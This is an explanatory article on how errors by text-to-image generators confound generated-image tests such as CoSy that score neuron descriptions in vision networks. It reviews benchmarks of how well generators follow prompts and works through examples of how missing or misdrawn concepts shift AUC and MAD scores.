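# Text-to-image errors as confounds in tests of neuron descriptions

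## How does a generated image test a neuron description?

A neural network for vision turns an image into numbers through a series of layers, the last of which gives an answer such as "coffee mug". Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in between represent. They usually study units, which are components of the network that each give a single number, called an activation, for each image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that takes the network's input and returns one number. This includes a single neuron, one channel of a convolutional network (a network that slides small filters across the image), and a weighted sum of many neurons.

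A description is a short text, such as "boats" or "snowy mountain", that is meant to identify what makes a unit respond. Oikarinen and colleagues expect it to cover the unit's whole behaviour, so that a reader can tell from it which images cause a high activation and which do not. "Boats" therefore implies both that boats raise the activation and that images without boats mostly leave it low.

Programs now write most neuron descriptions. Typically, a program collects the images that activate a neuron most and names something they share. Photographs of boats also share water, sky and a horizon, so the program can easily name the wrong thing. Its description therefore needs to be tested.

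Labelled photographs are the obvious material for testing a neuron description. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues built a method called Network Dissection around a collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures pixel by pixel. The method compares the regions where a unit is active with the regions that carry a given label, and divides the area of overlap by the combined area. A unit whose active regions coincide with the "boat" regions gets the label "boat".

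This works for words that are in the label set. A free-text description can contain anything, and no standard collection has labels for "curly dense coat" or "table-based exercise", two descriptions that recent methods have produced. The program in *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and lets a language model propose further descriptions. On average, the winning description for 25% of units came from the language model, which gives an idea of how much a fixed list misses. However, the program ranks its candidates by the unit's activation on generated images, so this figure also depends on the image generator.

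Human raters can handle free-text descriptions. In the common procedure, they see the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy collection of six photographs, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose that a unit responds only to pets. The three photographs that activate it all show pets, which are also animals, so raters give "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. They never see the bear, which should count against "animal". A fixed collection also has gaps. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that a description drawn from such a collection may reflect the collection's biases more than the unit's role, and that only new images made for the purpose can show which it reflects.

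### The CoSy procedure

A text-to-image generator can supply such images for almost any text. *CoSy* (Concept Synthesis; Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a standard test with three steps.

The test first places the description in a prompt. For networks that recognise objects, the template is "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]". An image generator, by default a freely available model called Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), then produces about 50 images from this prompt. Each image starts from fresh random noise, so the images differ.

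Next, the network processes the 50 drawings and a large set of control images, which are natural photographs of many subjects. For a network trained on ImageNet, the control images are ImageNet's validation photographs, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. The tester records the unit's activation on each image. Some units produce a map of values, one for each position in the image, which CoSy averages into one number.

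The last step compares the two groups of activations. Write b₁, …, bₘ for the activations on the m generated images and a₁, …, aₙ for those on the n control images. CoSy computes two scores. One is the AUC, the share of all pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more than the control image does:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a_i, b_j) \text{ with } a_i < b_j}{m \cdot n}$$

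This equals the probability that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random control image. Chance is 0.5. The other score is the mean activation difference, or MAD, which measures the distance between the two means in units of the control images' standard deviation:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_a}, \qquad s_a = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

In a toy example, the description is "boat", four generated images give activations of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and five control photographs give 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a generated image and a control. The images at 9, 7 and 5 each exceed all five controls, and the image at 3 exceeds three of them, so the AUC is (5 + 5 + 5 + 3) / 20 = 0.90. The generated mean is 6 and the control mean is 2. The control values differ from their mean by −2, −2, 0, 2 and 2. The squares of these differences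 add up to 16, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 4, so the standard deviation is 2. The MAD is therefore (6 − 2) / 2 = 2.

The two scores can diverge. If the strongest image gave 29 instead of 9, the AUC would stay at 0.90, since only the order counts, while the MAD would rise to (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5. A single image can therefore produce a high MAD. Once nearly every drawing exceeds nearly every photograph, the AUC is near its maximum and can no longer separate a good description from a better one. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that this happens often, so they use the plain mean activation to guide their search and keep AUC and MAD for the final comparison.

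Other groups use variants of this test. Ji and colleagues measure the share of generated images whose activation passes a threshold that only the top 1% of photographs reach. (With the highest control value, 4, as the threshold, the toy case would score three out of four.) *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which proposes a method for labelling units, reports a normalised mean activation on generated images alongside the AUC. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the procedure to descriptions of monkey visual neurons, using images from the generator Imagen 4.0. It rotates and shifts each image to find the layout that produces the strongest response, and does the same to random natural photographs, so that the search alone cannot produce a difference between the two sets.

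### Checks on units with known labels

Nobody knows the right description of a unit in the middle of a network. For a unit in the output layer, the class name provides one, because the "coffee mug" unit is trained to respond to photographs of coffee mugs. Kopf and colleagues therefore checked their test on output units, using the ImageNet class names as the correct descriptions.

They picked 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random and used two generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade, to make 50 images per class from each of five prompts. They then measured how closely the generated images resembled photographs of the same class, using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers so that similar contents get similar lists. CLIP can itself be wrong. A similarity of 1 would mean that two lists point in the same direction. SDXL with the close-up prompt scored highest, at 0.72.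 Stable Cascade reached 0.69 with the same prompt, and both generators fell to 0.64 with "a painting of [concept]". For photographs of scenes, the plainer "photo of [concept]" worked better than the close-up prompt. These differences are small. The standard deviation around each ImageNet average was 0.07 or 0.08, about as large as the gap between the best and worst prompts, so the average is a poor guide to any single class.

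Even if another model finds generated and natural images similar, the network under test may respond to them differently. Kopf and colleagues therefore ran generated and natural images of 50 classes through four networks and compared the activations of the output unit for each class. The median activation was slightly higher for generated images in all four networks, but the activations for the two groups overlapped heavily.

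The most informative check compared the score for a unit's real class name with the score for a randomly picked class name, using 50 output units in each network.

| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
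| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The true labels score close to the maximum and the random labels close to chance. When Kopf and colleagues removed the target class from the control images, the random labels' scores moved to between 0.49 and 0.52, and the true labels' scores did not change. This is good evidence that a correct description scores high when the generated images depict it well.

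The AUCs of the random labels varied widely around their averages, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.23. For ResNet18, a wrong label that scores 0.68 is only one standard deviation above the average wrong label. An AUC near 0.7 on a hidden unit is therefore weak evidence for a description, even though it is well above 0.5.

The check on true labels has a larger gap in its choice of descriptions. ImageNet classes name things such as mugs, submarines and beer bottles, and generators have been trained on many pictures of most of them. Descriptions of hidden units often don't name such things. Kopf and colleagues concede that a concept may be missing from a generator's training data and that abstract phrases like "white objects" are hard to draw. They suspect that this contributed to the near-chance scores of one description method, MILAN. The check left out such phrases, so it could not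 have revealed the problem.

A random class name is also a weak comparison. Someone studying a hidden unit usually has to choose between related descriptions such as "boat", "harbour" and "water", rather than between "boat" and "hard disc". A test can separate mugs from submarines perfectly and still fail to distinguish between related descriptions.

Even with a flawless generator, the test would favour descriptions that are too narrow, a bias that Oikarinen and colleagues trace to the design of the score. If the pet unit is described as "dog", every generated image of a dog activates it, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" because none of the images shows a cat. To measure the bias, they took units with a known concept, deleted half of the concept's labels at random, and checked whether each score fell. Correlation between labels and activations fell for 99% of units, but MAD fell for only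 60%, and the version of AUC that they attribute to CoSy fell for 53%.

### From description to activation

Four things follow one another in every generated-image test:

description → prompt → image content → activation

The tester controls the step from description to prompt, but the prompt can include instructions that the description never contained, such as "close up" or "realistic photo". The generator controls the step from prompt to image content. Only the step from image content to activation depends on the unit, and this is the only step the test is meant to measure. Yet CoSy computes its score from just the description's text and a list of activations, and doesn't require anyone to record what the images show.

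A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Let c stand for the possible contents of an image, such as "a boat on water" or "an empty lake". Then

$$\text{mean activation on the drawings} = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{prompt}) \times (\text{mean activation on images of } c)$$

The first factor, the share of drawings with content c, depends on the generator, while the second depends on the unit. The test measures only the sum, and different pairs of factors can give the same sum. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 8 on images with a boat and 2 on images without one, and half of the drawings for "boat" lack a boat. Its mean activation on the drawings is then 5. A unit that averages 5 on images with a boat would also give 5 if every drawing were correct, even though the description fits the first unit far better.

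So a low score may mean that the description is wrong, or that the description is right but the generated images don't match it. A high score may mean that the description is right, or that the images contain something else that activates the unit. For example, a unit that detects water could score high on the description "boat" because the generator put water under every boat. This ambiguity hardly arises for output units, because training fixes the right description in advance, so a high score is evidence that the images are right too. For hidden units, we know neither whether the description is right nor whether the images match it.

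Two recent results suggest that the image generator affects description scores in practice. Zaigrajew and colleagues used SDXL images to search for neuron descriptions, then scored the descriptions with CoSy, which also uses SDXL. When they searched with FLUX.1 instead and kept the scoring the same, the CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of rival methods. A second evaluation used photographs instead of generated images. It correlated each unit's activations with a model's estimate of how well the description fits each photograph, and the two versions did equally well. The most likely reason for the difference on CoSy is therefore that the SDXL descriptions were selected using images from the same generator that made the test images.

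The other result, from satellite images, is harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues applied their variant of the test to a network trained on satellite images and to one trained on ordinary scenes. With descriptions from the established method CLIP-Dissect, the share of generated images that strongly activated the neuron fell from 57% for ordinary scenes to 43% for satellite images. With descriptions from their own method, it fell from 84% to 75%. The generated images differed visibly from real aerial views in perspective and texture, but the programs that wrote the descriptions were also working outside their usual domain. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to both problems, and the rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

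Generator errors fall into four kinds. The table gives an invented example of each and shows whether it can raise or lower the score, compared with images that show the description correctly, cover its full variety, and add nothing else that affects the unit.

| Kind of error | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or misdrawn concept | "Harpsichord" yields a grand piano | Down for a right description; up for a wrong one if the unit responds to the substitute |
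| Unrequested context | "Boat" yields a boat on open water | Up if the unit responds to the water; down if the water lowers its activation |
| Wrongly combined parts | "A red car and a blue house" yields a blue car and a red house | Down if the unit needs the stated combination; up if it responds to the mistaken one |
| Stereotyped rendering | "Teapot" always yields a round white china pot | Up if the unit responds only to that typical look; down if it responds mainly to other kinds of teapot |

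In every row, generator error can raise or lower the score, depending on the unit under study. A tester therefore cannot correct for the error by adding a fixed allowance to each score.

Even if the generator drew every image correctly, a unit may respond differently to a synthetic image than to a photograph of the same things. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, found that 42 of the 64 units in one layer of a scene classifier had lower average activations on images generated from text than on photographs. They matched the content only by listing the photograph's objects in the prompt, so drawing errors may account for part of the drop.

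## How often do image generators depart from the prompt?

Prompt adherence is the degree to which a generated image shows what its prompt asks for. The adherence rate, q, is the share of a prompt's images that show the requested concept correctly. If 40 of 50 images for "harpsichord" show a harpsichord, q is 0.8. Extra content doesn't lower q, so an image of a boat on water counts as correct for "boat".

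Developers of image generators use benchmarks to measure adherence to prompts. A benchmark consists of a fixed list of prompts and a judge, either a person or a program, that marks each image right or wrong. Because benchmark scores are averages over many prompts, they give only a first guess at q for a new description.

### Scores by kind of request

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests image generators on 553 short prompts, built from six templates and the names of 80 everyday objects, with four images generated per prompt. A program scores each image, using an object detector (a model that finds and outlines objects) to check the objects, counts and positions, and CLIP to identify the colours. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

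| Request | Example | Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | "a photo of a bench" | 80 | 97% | 98% |
| Two objects | "a photo of a bench and a cow" | 99 | 38% | 74% |
| One object with a colour | "a photo of a red bench" | 94 | 76% | 85% |
| Two objects with different colours | "a photo of a red bench and a blue cow" | 100 | 6% | 23% |
| Two objects in a stated position | "a photo of a bench below a cow" | 100 | 4% | 15% |
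| Two, three or four of one object | "a photo of three benches" | 80 | 35% | 39% |

Both generators are now well behind the best. Their scores matter here only because published neuron tests rest on images from such models.

Image generators almost always show a common object when the prompt names only that object, and most errors occur when prompts combine objects or properties. SDXL omits at least one object in about a quarter of the images that should contain two. When the prompt also gives each object its own colour, SDXL gets both objects and both colours right in fewer than a quarter of images. Attaching each property to the right object is called attribute binding.

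For newer generators, GenEval's automatic scores are too low. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each image again. The scores were close for SDXL, at 57% correct overall by human judgment and 54% by GenEval. They were 73% and 63% for FLUX.1-dev, and 93% and 75% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval's object detector was trained on ordinary photographs and often fails to recognise objects in newer generators' images.

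Kamath and colleagues also tried prompts that a language model had expanded into detailed scenes, which raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 73% to 95%. In a neuron test, these longer prompts would be a problem because they add content that the original prompt didn't include. One expansion of "two backpacks" placed them on a wooden floor, and the unit under study may respond to wood.

Since the best generators now pass nearly all of GenEval's prompts, Kamath and colleagues built a harder benchmark. It has 800 prompts of three to ten parts each, where a part is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. People judged half of the prompts part by part, with these results for unexpanded prompts:

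| Judged correct by people | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 74% | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Attributes | 42% | 68% | 86% | 91% |
| Counts | 29% | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| Positions | 16% | 37% | 60% | 70% |
| Actions, such as "chasing" | 29% | 44% | 71% | 87% |
| Whole prompt, three parts | 24% | 48% | 58% | 58% |
| Whole prompt, all lengths | 4% | 15% | 27% | 31% |

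SDXL scores 74% for objects here, compared with 98% for single objects in GenEval. Some of the drop may be because half of the 40 objects are new, but more of it is probably because the prompts are crowded. The templates also combine things at random, producing requests like a green bagel beside a metal flamingo. Most neuron descriptions are easier than that, so the whole-prompt scores underestimate how often generators follow them.

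Neither benchmark has a category for negation. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) lists negation among the seemingly simple requests that generators are known to struggle with, but doesn't give a rate. None of these sources gives a tester a starting estimate of the error rate for a description like "street without cars".

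### The strongest generators of 2026

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) compares FLUX.1-dev directly with current models. Its 801 prompts are deliberately hard, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, answers simple questions about each image and helps to mark the relevant objects. A script then checks the counts, angles or sums, and an image gets a full score only if it meets every condition. The benchmark leaves out images in which the objects were not marked successfully.

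| Share of tasks with full marks | FLUX.1-dev | GPT-Image-2.5 | Seedream 5.0 Pro | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and precision | 3.3% | 13.2% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 3.3% | 18.4% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| Requests that contradict common sense | 2.9% | 23.0% | 24.1% | 27.8% |
| All nine categories | 3.5% | 14.9% | 15.1% | 23.9% |

The best commercial generators score far higher than FLUX.1-dev on these difficult requests, though we can infer little from the scores about how well any of the four would draw a boat. The openly available models have improved much less. FLUX.2-dev gets full marks on 3.5% of tasks, the same as its predecessor, FLUX.1-dev, although it does somewhat better when Hu and colleagues give partial credit (10.3 points against 7.7). A researcher who needs a generator that runs on local machines can't assume that a newer version will follow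 hard prompts better.

GenEval, GenEval 2 and GenOlympiad leave out Stable Cascade, the second generator in the original CoSy experiments. A tester who uses Stable Cascade has to measure separately how well it follows prompts.

### Why benchmark averages can mislead

A generator's average score doesn't show how much its accuracy varies between prompts. If a generator always drew 78 of GenEval's 80 objects correctly and always failed on the other two, it would score 97.5% for single objects, but q would be 0 for a unit whose description names one of those two.

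The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Ghosh and colleagues took their 80 objects from the labels of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, because most good object detectors are trained on it. Their benchmark therefore contains only objects that a detector can already recognise, which tend to be common. It has no counterpart to neuron descriptions such as "curly dense coat". GenEval 2 includes surface properties like "striped", "checkered" and "wooden", but always on a named object. A unit may respond to stripes on any surface, and the prompt "stripes" is a different request from "a striped suitcase".

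T2I-CompBench, another benchmark from 2023, also covers texture. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's extended version uses a question-answering model to judge attributes and an object detector to judge positions. Some of the benchmark's prompts are abstract. Kamath and colleagues single out one about the rich flavours of an aged wine, for which it is unclear what a correct image would show. Abstract neuron descriptions raise the same problem, because q has no definite value until the tester decides which images count as correct.

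Newer work is not necessarily more relevant to neuron tests. To train a model that judges generated images, Marjit and colleagues started from 1.8 million prompts written by real users, discarded the short ones and favoured the complex ones, whereas neuron descriptions are usually only a few words long.

### A search through nouns and attributes

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a fixed list of prompts with a search. It uses 758 nouns and 437 attributes, including colours, materials, actions and weather, with a language model ruling out implausible pairs. The search tries each noun alone, then with one attribute, then with two, which gives about 7.36 million possible prompts.

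For each prompt, the generator makes 25 images. A vision-language model then answers multiple-choice questions about them, picking the noun and each attribute from a list of similar alternatives. It can also choose "others", or decline to answer if the object is too distorted. A prompt fails if fewer than 80% of the answers match it. The search then skips every longer prompt built on the failed one, so if "dog" fails, it never tries "jumping dog". This greatly reduces computation and leaves the shortest version of each failing prompt.

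Chen and colleagues ran the full search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on SDXL Turbo, a fast variant of SDXL that generates an image in a single step.

| Prompt | Failures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Failures, SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Noun alone | 162 of 758 (21.3%) | 91 of 758 (12.0%) |
| Noun and one attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 (84.1%) | 108,111 of 150,170 (72.0%) |
| Noun and two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 (44.0%) | 331,740 of 889,487 (37.3%) |

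The result for nouns alone is the most useful for neuron tests. In GenEval, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew single objects correctly 97% of the time, but in *FailureAtlas* more than a fifth of nouns fall below 80%. Although the two studies use different judges, the one in *FailureAtlas* agreed with people on 96% of nouns, so its mistakes are unlikely to account for most of the gap. The wider vocabulary in *FailureAtlas* is the better explanation. The noun result may even understate the problem for neuron tests, because Chen and colleagues left out proper names and very specific concepts, which neuron descriptions often contain.

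The failure rates for attributes are less reliable because the judge agreed with people on only 84% of attributes (86% according to the paper's appendix). If most of the disagreements were good images that the judge rejected, even a perfectly drawn attribute would score close to the 80% threshold. The 84.1% failure rate for nouns with one attribute is therefore probably too high. The search had already removed two-attribute prompts whose shorter versions failed, so the lower failure rates for two attributes don't mean that such prompts are easier.

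Individual failures can be hard to predict. SDXL Turbo often failed to draw a recognisable screwdriver, and it produced a paper aeroplane for "paper helicopter". In a smaller set of trials, FLUX.1-dev often got the colour wrong when asked for a grey camera, but consistently got other colours right.

Rarity in the training data explains some of this. Chen and colleagues sampled a million items from Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data and found that the words it draws badly are, on average, less frequent there. But "badminton" and "sensor" failed though they are relatively frequent, so low frequency is a useful warning sign, but checking it can't replace looking at the images.

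### A search without a word list

Bohacek and colleagues looked for gaps without choosing any words in advance. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a very large web collection used to train many generators, and generated images from each caption with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. The vision model DINOv2 turned each original and generated image into a list of features. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then rewrote each list as a combination of a few concepts from a learned dictionary of 32,000.

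For each concept k, they compared its average activation on the two sets of images:

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\text{mean activation on generated images} - \text{mean activation on original images}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A δ of 0.5 means the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Since σ(2.2) is about 0.9, either label requires the averages to differ by at least roughly 2.2.

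All four generators suppressed some concepts and exaggerated others, and the distribution of errors had a longer tail on the suppression side. Its skewness ranged from −0.23 for Kandinsky to −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (a symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0). Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while exaggerated ones included wood backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. Concepts that are rare in the original images tended to show larger differences, consistent with what Chen and colleagues found for words.

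The errors also depend on the generator. The δ values of the two Stable Diffusion versions correlated at 0.82, but Stable Diffusion 1.5's correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three generators drew. A second generator can therefore expose some omissions. It may help less with exaggerated concepts, because Bohacek and colleagues found no clear case of exaggeration specific to one generator.

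This search finds textures and backgrounds that benchmarks built from object names miss. However, δ can't be converted into q, because web captions often leave out much of what an image shows. If the caption doesn't mention the bird feeder, a generator that omits it has still followed the prompt. The method also can't find concepts that DINOv2 represents poorly, and 10,000 images contain few examples of rare concepts.

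### What a tester can infer about q

For a single common object, such as "boat", q is probably close to 1 with SDXL or a stronger generator. With SDXL, a reasonable first guess is 0.85 for one object with a stated colour and closer to 0.25 for two objects with different colours. The evidence doesn't support any number for a rare noun, a texture or an abstract phrase. With SDXL Turbo, q fell below 0.8 for about one noun in eight, but we can't tell from that rate whether a new noun is one of them.

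Someone has to check the images for those descriptions. The result applies only to the generator, prompt template and settings that produced the images, and expanding the prompt requires a new check. The result may not hold for a similar description either, as the grey camera shows.

A CoSy test already provides about 50 images per description. If 45 of them show the concept, the share for that test is exactly 0.9, and this is the share that affects its score. It is less certain as an estimate for future images from the same prompt, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.79 to 0.96. Smaller samples are less reliable. With 25 images, the measured share for a prompt whose true q is 0.85 will fall below 0.8 about one time in six.

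## What happens when the concept is missing or misdrawn?

Every pair that counts towards the AUC contains exactly one generated image. We can therefore sort the pairs by whether that image shows the concept. If q is the share of correct images in the test, the AUC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUC} = q \times \text{AUC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-q) \times \text{AUC}_{\text{failed}}$$

AUC_correct is the score that the correct images would get on their own, and AUC_failed is the score of the rest. MAD mixes in the same way. The mean activation on all the generated images is a weighted average of the means for correct and failed images, and the control photographs, which supply the other numbers in the formula, stay the same:

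$$\text{MAD} = q \times \text{MAD}_{\text{correct}} + (1-q) \times \text{MAD}_{\text{failed}}$$

AUC_failed has no fixed value because a failed image can show anything, but 0.5 is a sensible first guess. When Kopf and colleagues tested output units, random class names had an average AUC slightly below 0.5.

Suppose that a unit responds to harpsichords, and that the description "harpsichord" would have an AUC of 0.98 if every generated image were correct. If the generator draws only half of the images correctly and the other half score at chance, the AUC falls to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74. The less accurate description "wooden furniture" has an AUC of 0.85, because harpsichords look somewhat like wooden furniture. If the generator always draws wooden furniture correctly, the less accurate description scores 0.11 higher.

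A failure rate below one half can reverse the ranking. With 50 images, "harpsichord" falls behind a rival with an AUC of 0.85 once 14 of its images fail, and behind a rival at 0.95 once four fail. Published differences between description methods are often even smaller. On these assumptions, two extra failures in every 50 images would produce a gap of 0.02 in AUC.

Missing or misdrawn concepts lower MAD just as much. For ResNet18's output units, the average MAD was 6.46 for the true names and −0.11 for random names, so a test of a true name in which half the images failed would give about 3.2.

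In practice, a generator that can't draw a harpsichord usually draws something related rather than something random. If the substitute scores one standard deviation (0.21 for ResNet18) below or above the average random label, the score for "harpsichord" falls from 0.74 to 0.62 or rises to 0.83. A substitute can also raise the score of a wrong description. Suppose the unit actually responds to grand pianos, which score 0.98, while harpsichords score only 0.70. If half of the "harpsichord" images show grand pianos, the wrong description scores 0.84.

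Someone has to look at the images to tell whether low activations come from failed images or from a description that is too broad. A mixture of correct and failed images tends to produce one cluster of high activations and one of low activations, but a description that is too broad produces the same pattern. If a unit responds only to dogs and the description is "pet", the dogs activate it and the cats don't, even though every image is correct.

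### One unit and a dozen prompts

Generators sometimes miss a concept because it is rare in the training data, as the word search by Chen and colleagues showed. Other reasons are easier to see when a method tries many prompts for the same unit, as LINE, the search method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, does.

LINE first measures the unit's activation on 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It puts the five class names with the highest activation on a scoreboard, along with five random ones, and rescores all ten on generated images. Then a small language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new description of one to three words. SDXL generates five images of it, and the unit's mean activation on them becomes the score. After ten rounds, the language model summarizes the three best descriptions. LINE scores the summary too and returns the highest-scoring description.

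Zaigrajew and colleagues published the full trace for one unit in a ResNet50 trained on photographs of scenes. LINE labelled it "weightlifting".

| Description | Where it came from | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| weightlifting | Round 3 | 1.46 |
| pool table | Starting list | 0.88 |
| dumbbell | Starting list, again in round 8 | 0.72 |
| table-based exercise | Summary | 0.66 |
| weight bar | Round 10 | 0.64 |
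| barbell | Starting list, again in round 9 | 0.62 |
| parallel bars | Starting list, again in round 1 | 0.35 |
| iron | Round 6 | 0.23 |
| heavy bar | Round 7 | 0.18 |
| weighted axis | Round 5 | 0.16 |
| flat surface | Round 2 | 0.11 |
| bar | Round 4 | 0.10 |

The language model's reasoning for "weighted axis" was that dumbbells and barbells both have a central axis with weights attached. The name describes their shape reasonably well, but it scored lower than "beer glass", an unrelated name on the starting list that scored 0.19. Zaigrajew and colleagues give "weighted axis" as an example of a concept that the generator failed to draw.

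"Barbell", "weight bar" and "heavy bar" mean nearly the same thing to a person thinking about a gym, but they scored 0.62, 0.64 and 0.18. The unit was the same each time, so the difference has to come from the images. Some of it may be chance, since each description had only five images, but a generator can also easily produce a plain metal rod for "heavy bar".

"Bar" on its own, which scored 0.10, has several common meanings, including a place that serves drinks. The language model used it for the long handle of a piece of exercise equipment, but nothing in the prompt conveyed that. A person can easily resolve this ambiguity by reading the unit's description next to its top photographs, but a generator receives only the words.

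A similar ambiguity may explain an odd result for another unit, in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. LINE labelled the unit "organ", and the five images generated from that label produced a mean activation of 3.55. Only 1% of photographs activated the unit above 2.26. Yet the same label scored an AUC of 0.52 in the CoSy test, which is about chance. Both steps used SDXL, but with different prompt templates, and CoSy's standard template for ImageNet networks specifies a close-up. A close-up of an organ could well show a heart or a liver rather than a musical instrument. This is a guess, since Zaigrajew and colleagues don't discuss the case.

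Three methods independently gave almost the same label to a unit in a ResNet18 trained on scenes: "swim suit" (LINE), "swimwear" (CLIP-Dissect) and "swimsuit" (INVERT, which chooses among dataset labels). The unit's mean activation on LINE's images of a swim suit was 5.52, about twice the level that only 1% of photographs exceed. But the CoSy AUCs for the three labels were 0.42, 0.29 and 0.50, respectively. Either CoSy's test images failed to show swimwear, or they showed it in a form that the unit doesn't respond to, perhaps as a garment laid out without a swimmer or a pool. In either case, these scores aren't enough to conclude that the labels are wrong.

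To vary its images, LINE adds a random camera angle and type of lighting to every prompt. A prompt might read "A realistic photo of a weighted axis, aerial view, cinematic lighting". Zaigrajew and colleagues found that for highly abstract concepts, the angle and lighting often overshadowed the concept. The generator can show a definite object like a barbell from above or in dim light, but "weighted axis" describes so little that the other words determine what the picture looks like.

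### MILAN and the early layers

The CoSy experiments contain a larger case of the same problem. Kopf and colleagues compared three description methods on 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks. MILAN writes free text with a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of image regions. CLIP-Dissect picks from the 20,000 most common English words plus the dataset's class names, and INVERT picks from labels.

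| Average AUC | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN is close to chance everywhere. The phrases that Kopf and colleagues partly blame for this include "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns".

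The mixture formula shows how much drawing errors could have contributed. If MILAN's descriptions of ResNet18 units were as good as CLIP-Dissect's but only a quarter of their images were correct, the expected AUC would be 0.25 × 0.93 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.61, which is what MILAN scored. Poor descriptions with accurate images could give the same score. But two of the methods chose from lists of ordinary words and labels, most of them much easier to draw than MILAN's phrases, which gave those methods an advantage unrelated to the units.

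Testing MILAN on photographs would settle the matter, but neither Kopf and colleagues nor Zaigrajew and colleagues did so. Zaigrajew and colleagues did test another method that writes free text, Describe-and-Dissect, on both generated images and photographs. On CoSy's AUC, which uses generated images, Describe-and-Dissect scored below CLIP-Dissect on each of the four convolutional networks in their comparison, averaging 0.83 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.89. On their correlation measure, which uses photographs, Describe-and-Dissect scored higher on all four networks, averaging about 0.06 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.03. So the ranking of two methods can depend on whether the images are generated.

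Drawing errors are only one possible reason for this reversal. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the method's low AUC to its use of image crops, which lead it to produce broad descriptions such as "various perched creatures". The AUC's bias towards narrow descriptions would lower the scores of these, whereas a correlation over all photographs favours broad descriptions. The correlations are also tiny for every method. Still, anyone who had used only CoSy would have picked CLIP-Dissect with some confidence.

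The same doubt applies to early layers, where units mostly respond to simple things such as colours, edges and textures. Kopf and colleagues tested four methods on 50 units from each of five layers of ResNet18, and the scores generally rose from the early layers to the late ones. They concluded that the methods describe early units less accurately.

Their examples give this conclusion some support. For a few units in the second layer, they compared the descriptions with images computed to activate the units strongly. The units appeared to detect simple patterns, while the methods mostly named complex objects. Those descriptions look wrong whether or not a generator can draw them. But a better method might not have scored higher. If it had given the correct description, "thin diagonal lines", the generator would have had to draw that, and a photograph-like image of such lines could take almost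 any form. Ordinary photographs also contain plenty of lines, so even good drawings might not beat the control images by much.

LINE's average AUC stayed above 0.8 in every layer tested, including the earliest, which is surprising because it starts from the names of ImageNet objects. Zaigrajew and colleagues take this as a sign that the search makes up for an unsuitable starting list. That may well be partly true, since the language model can propose textures. But the search can also succeed by finding an object whose generated images happen to be full of the right texture. For example, "zebra" would score well for a unit that detects stripes, but would be a misleading description of it.

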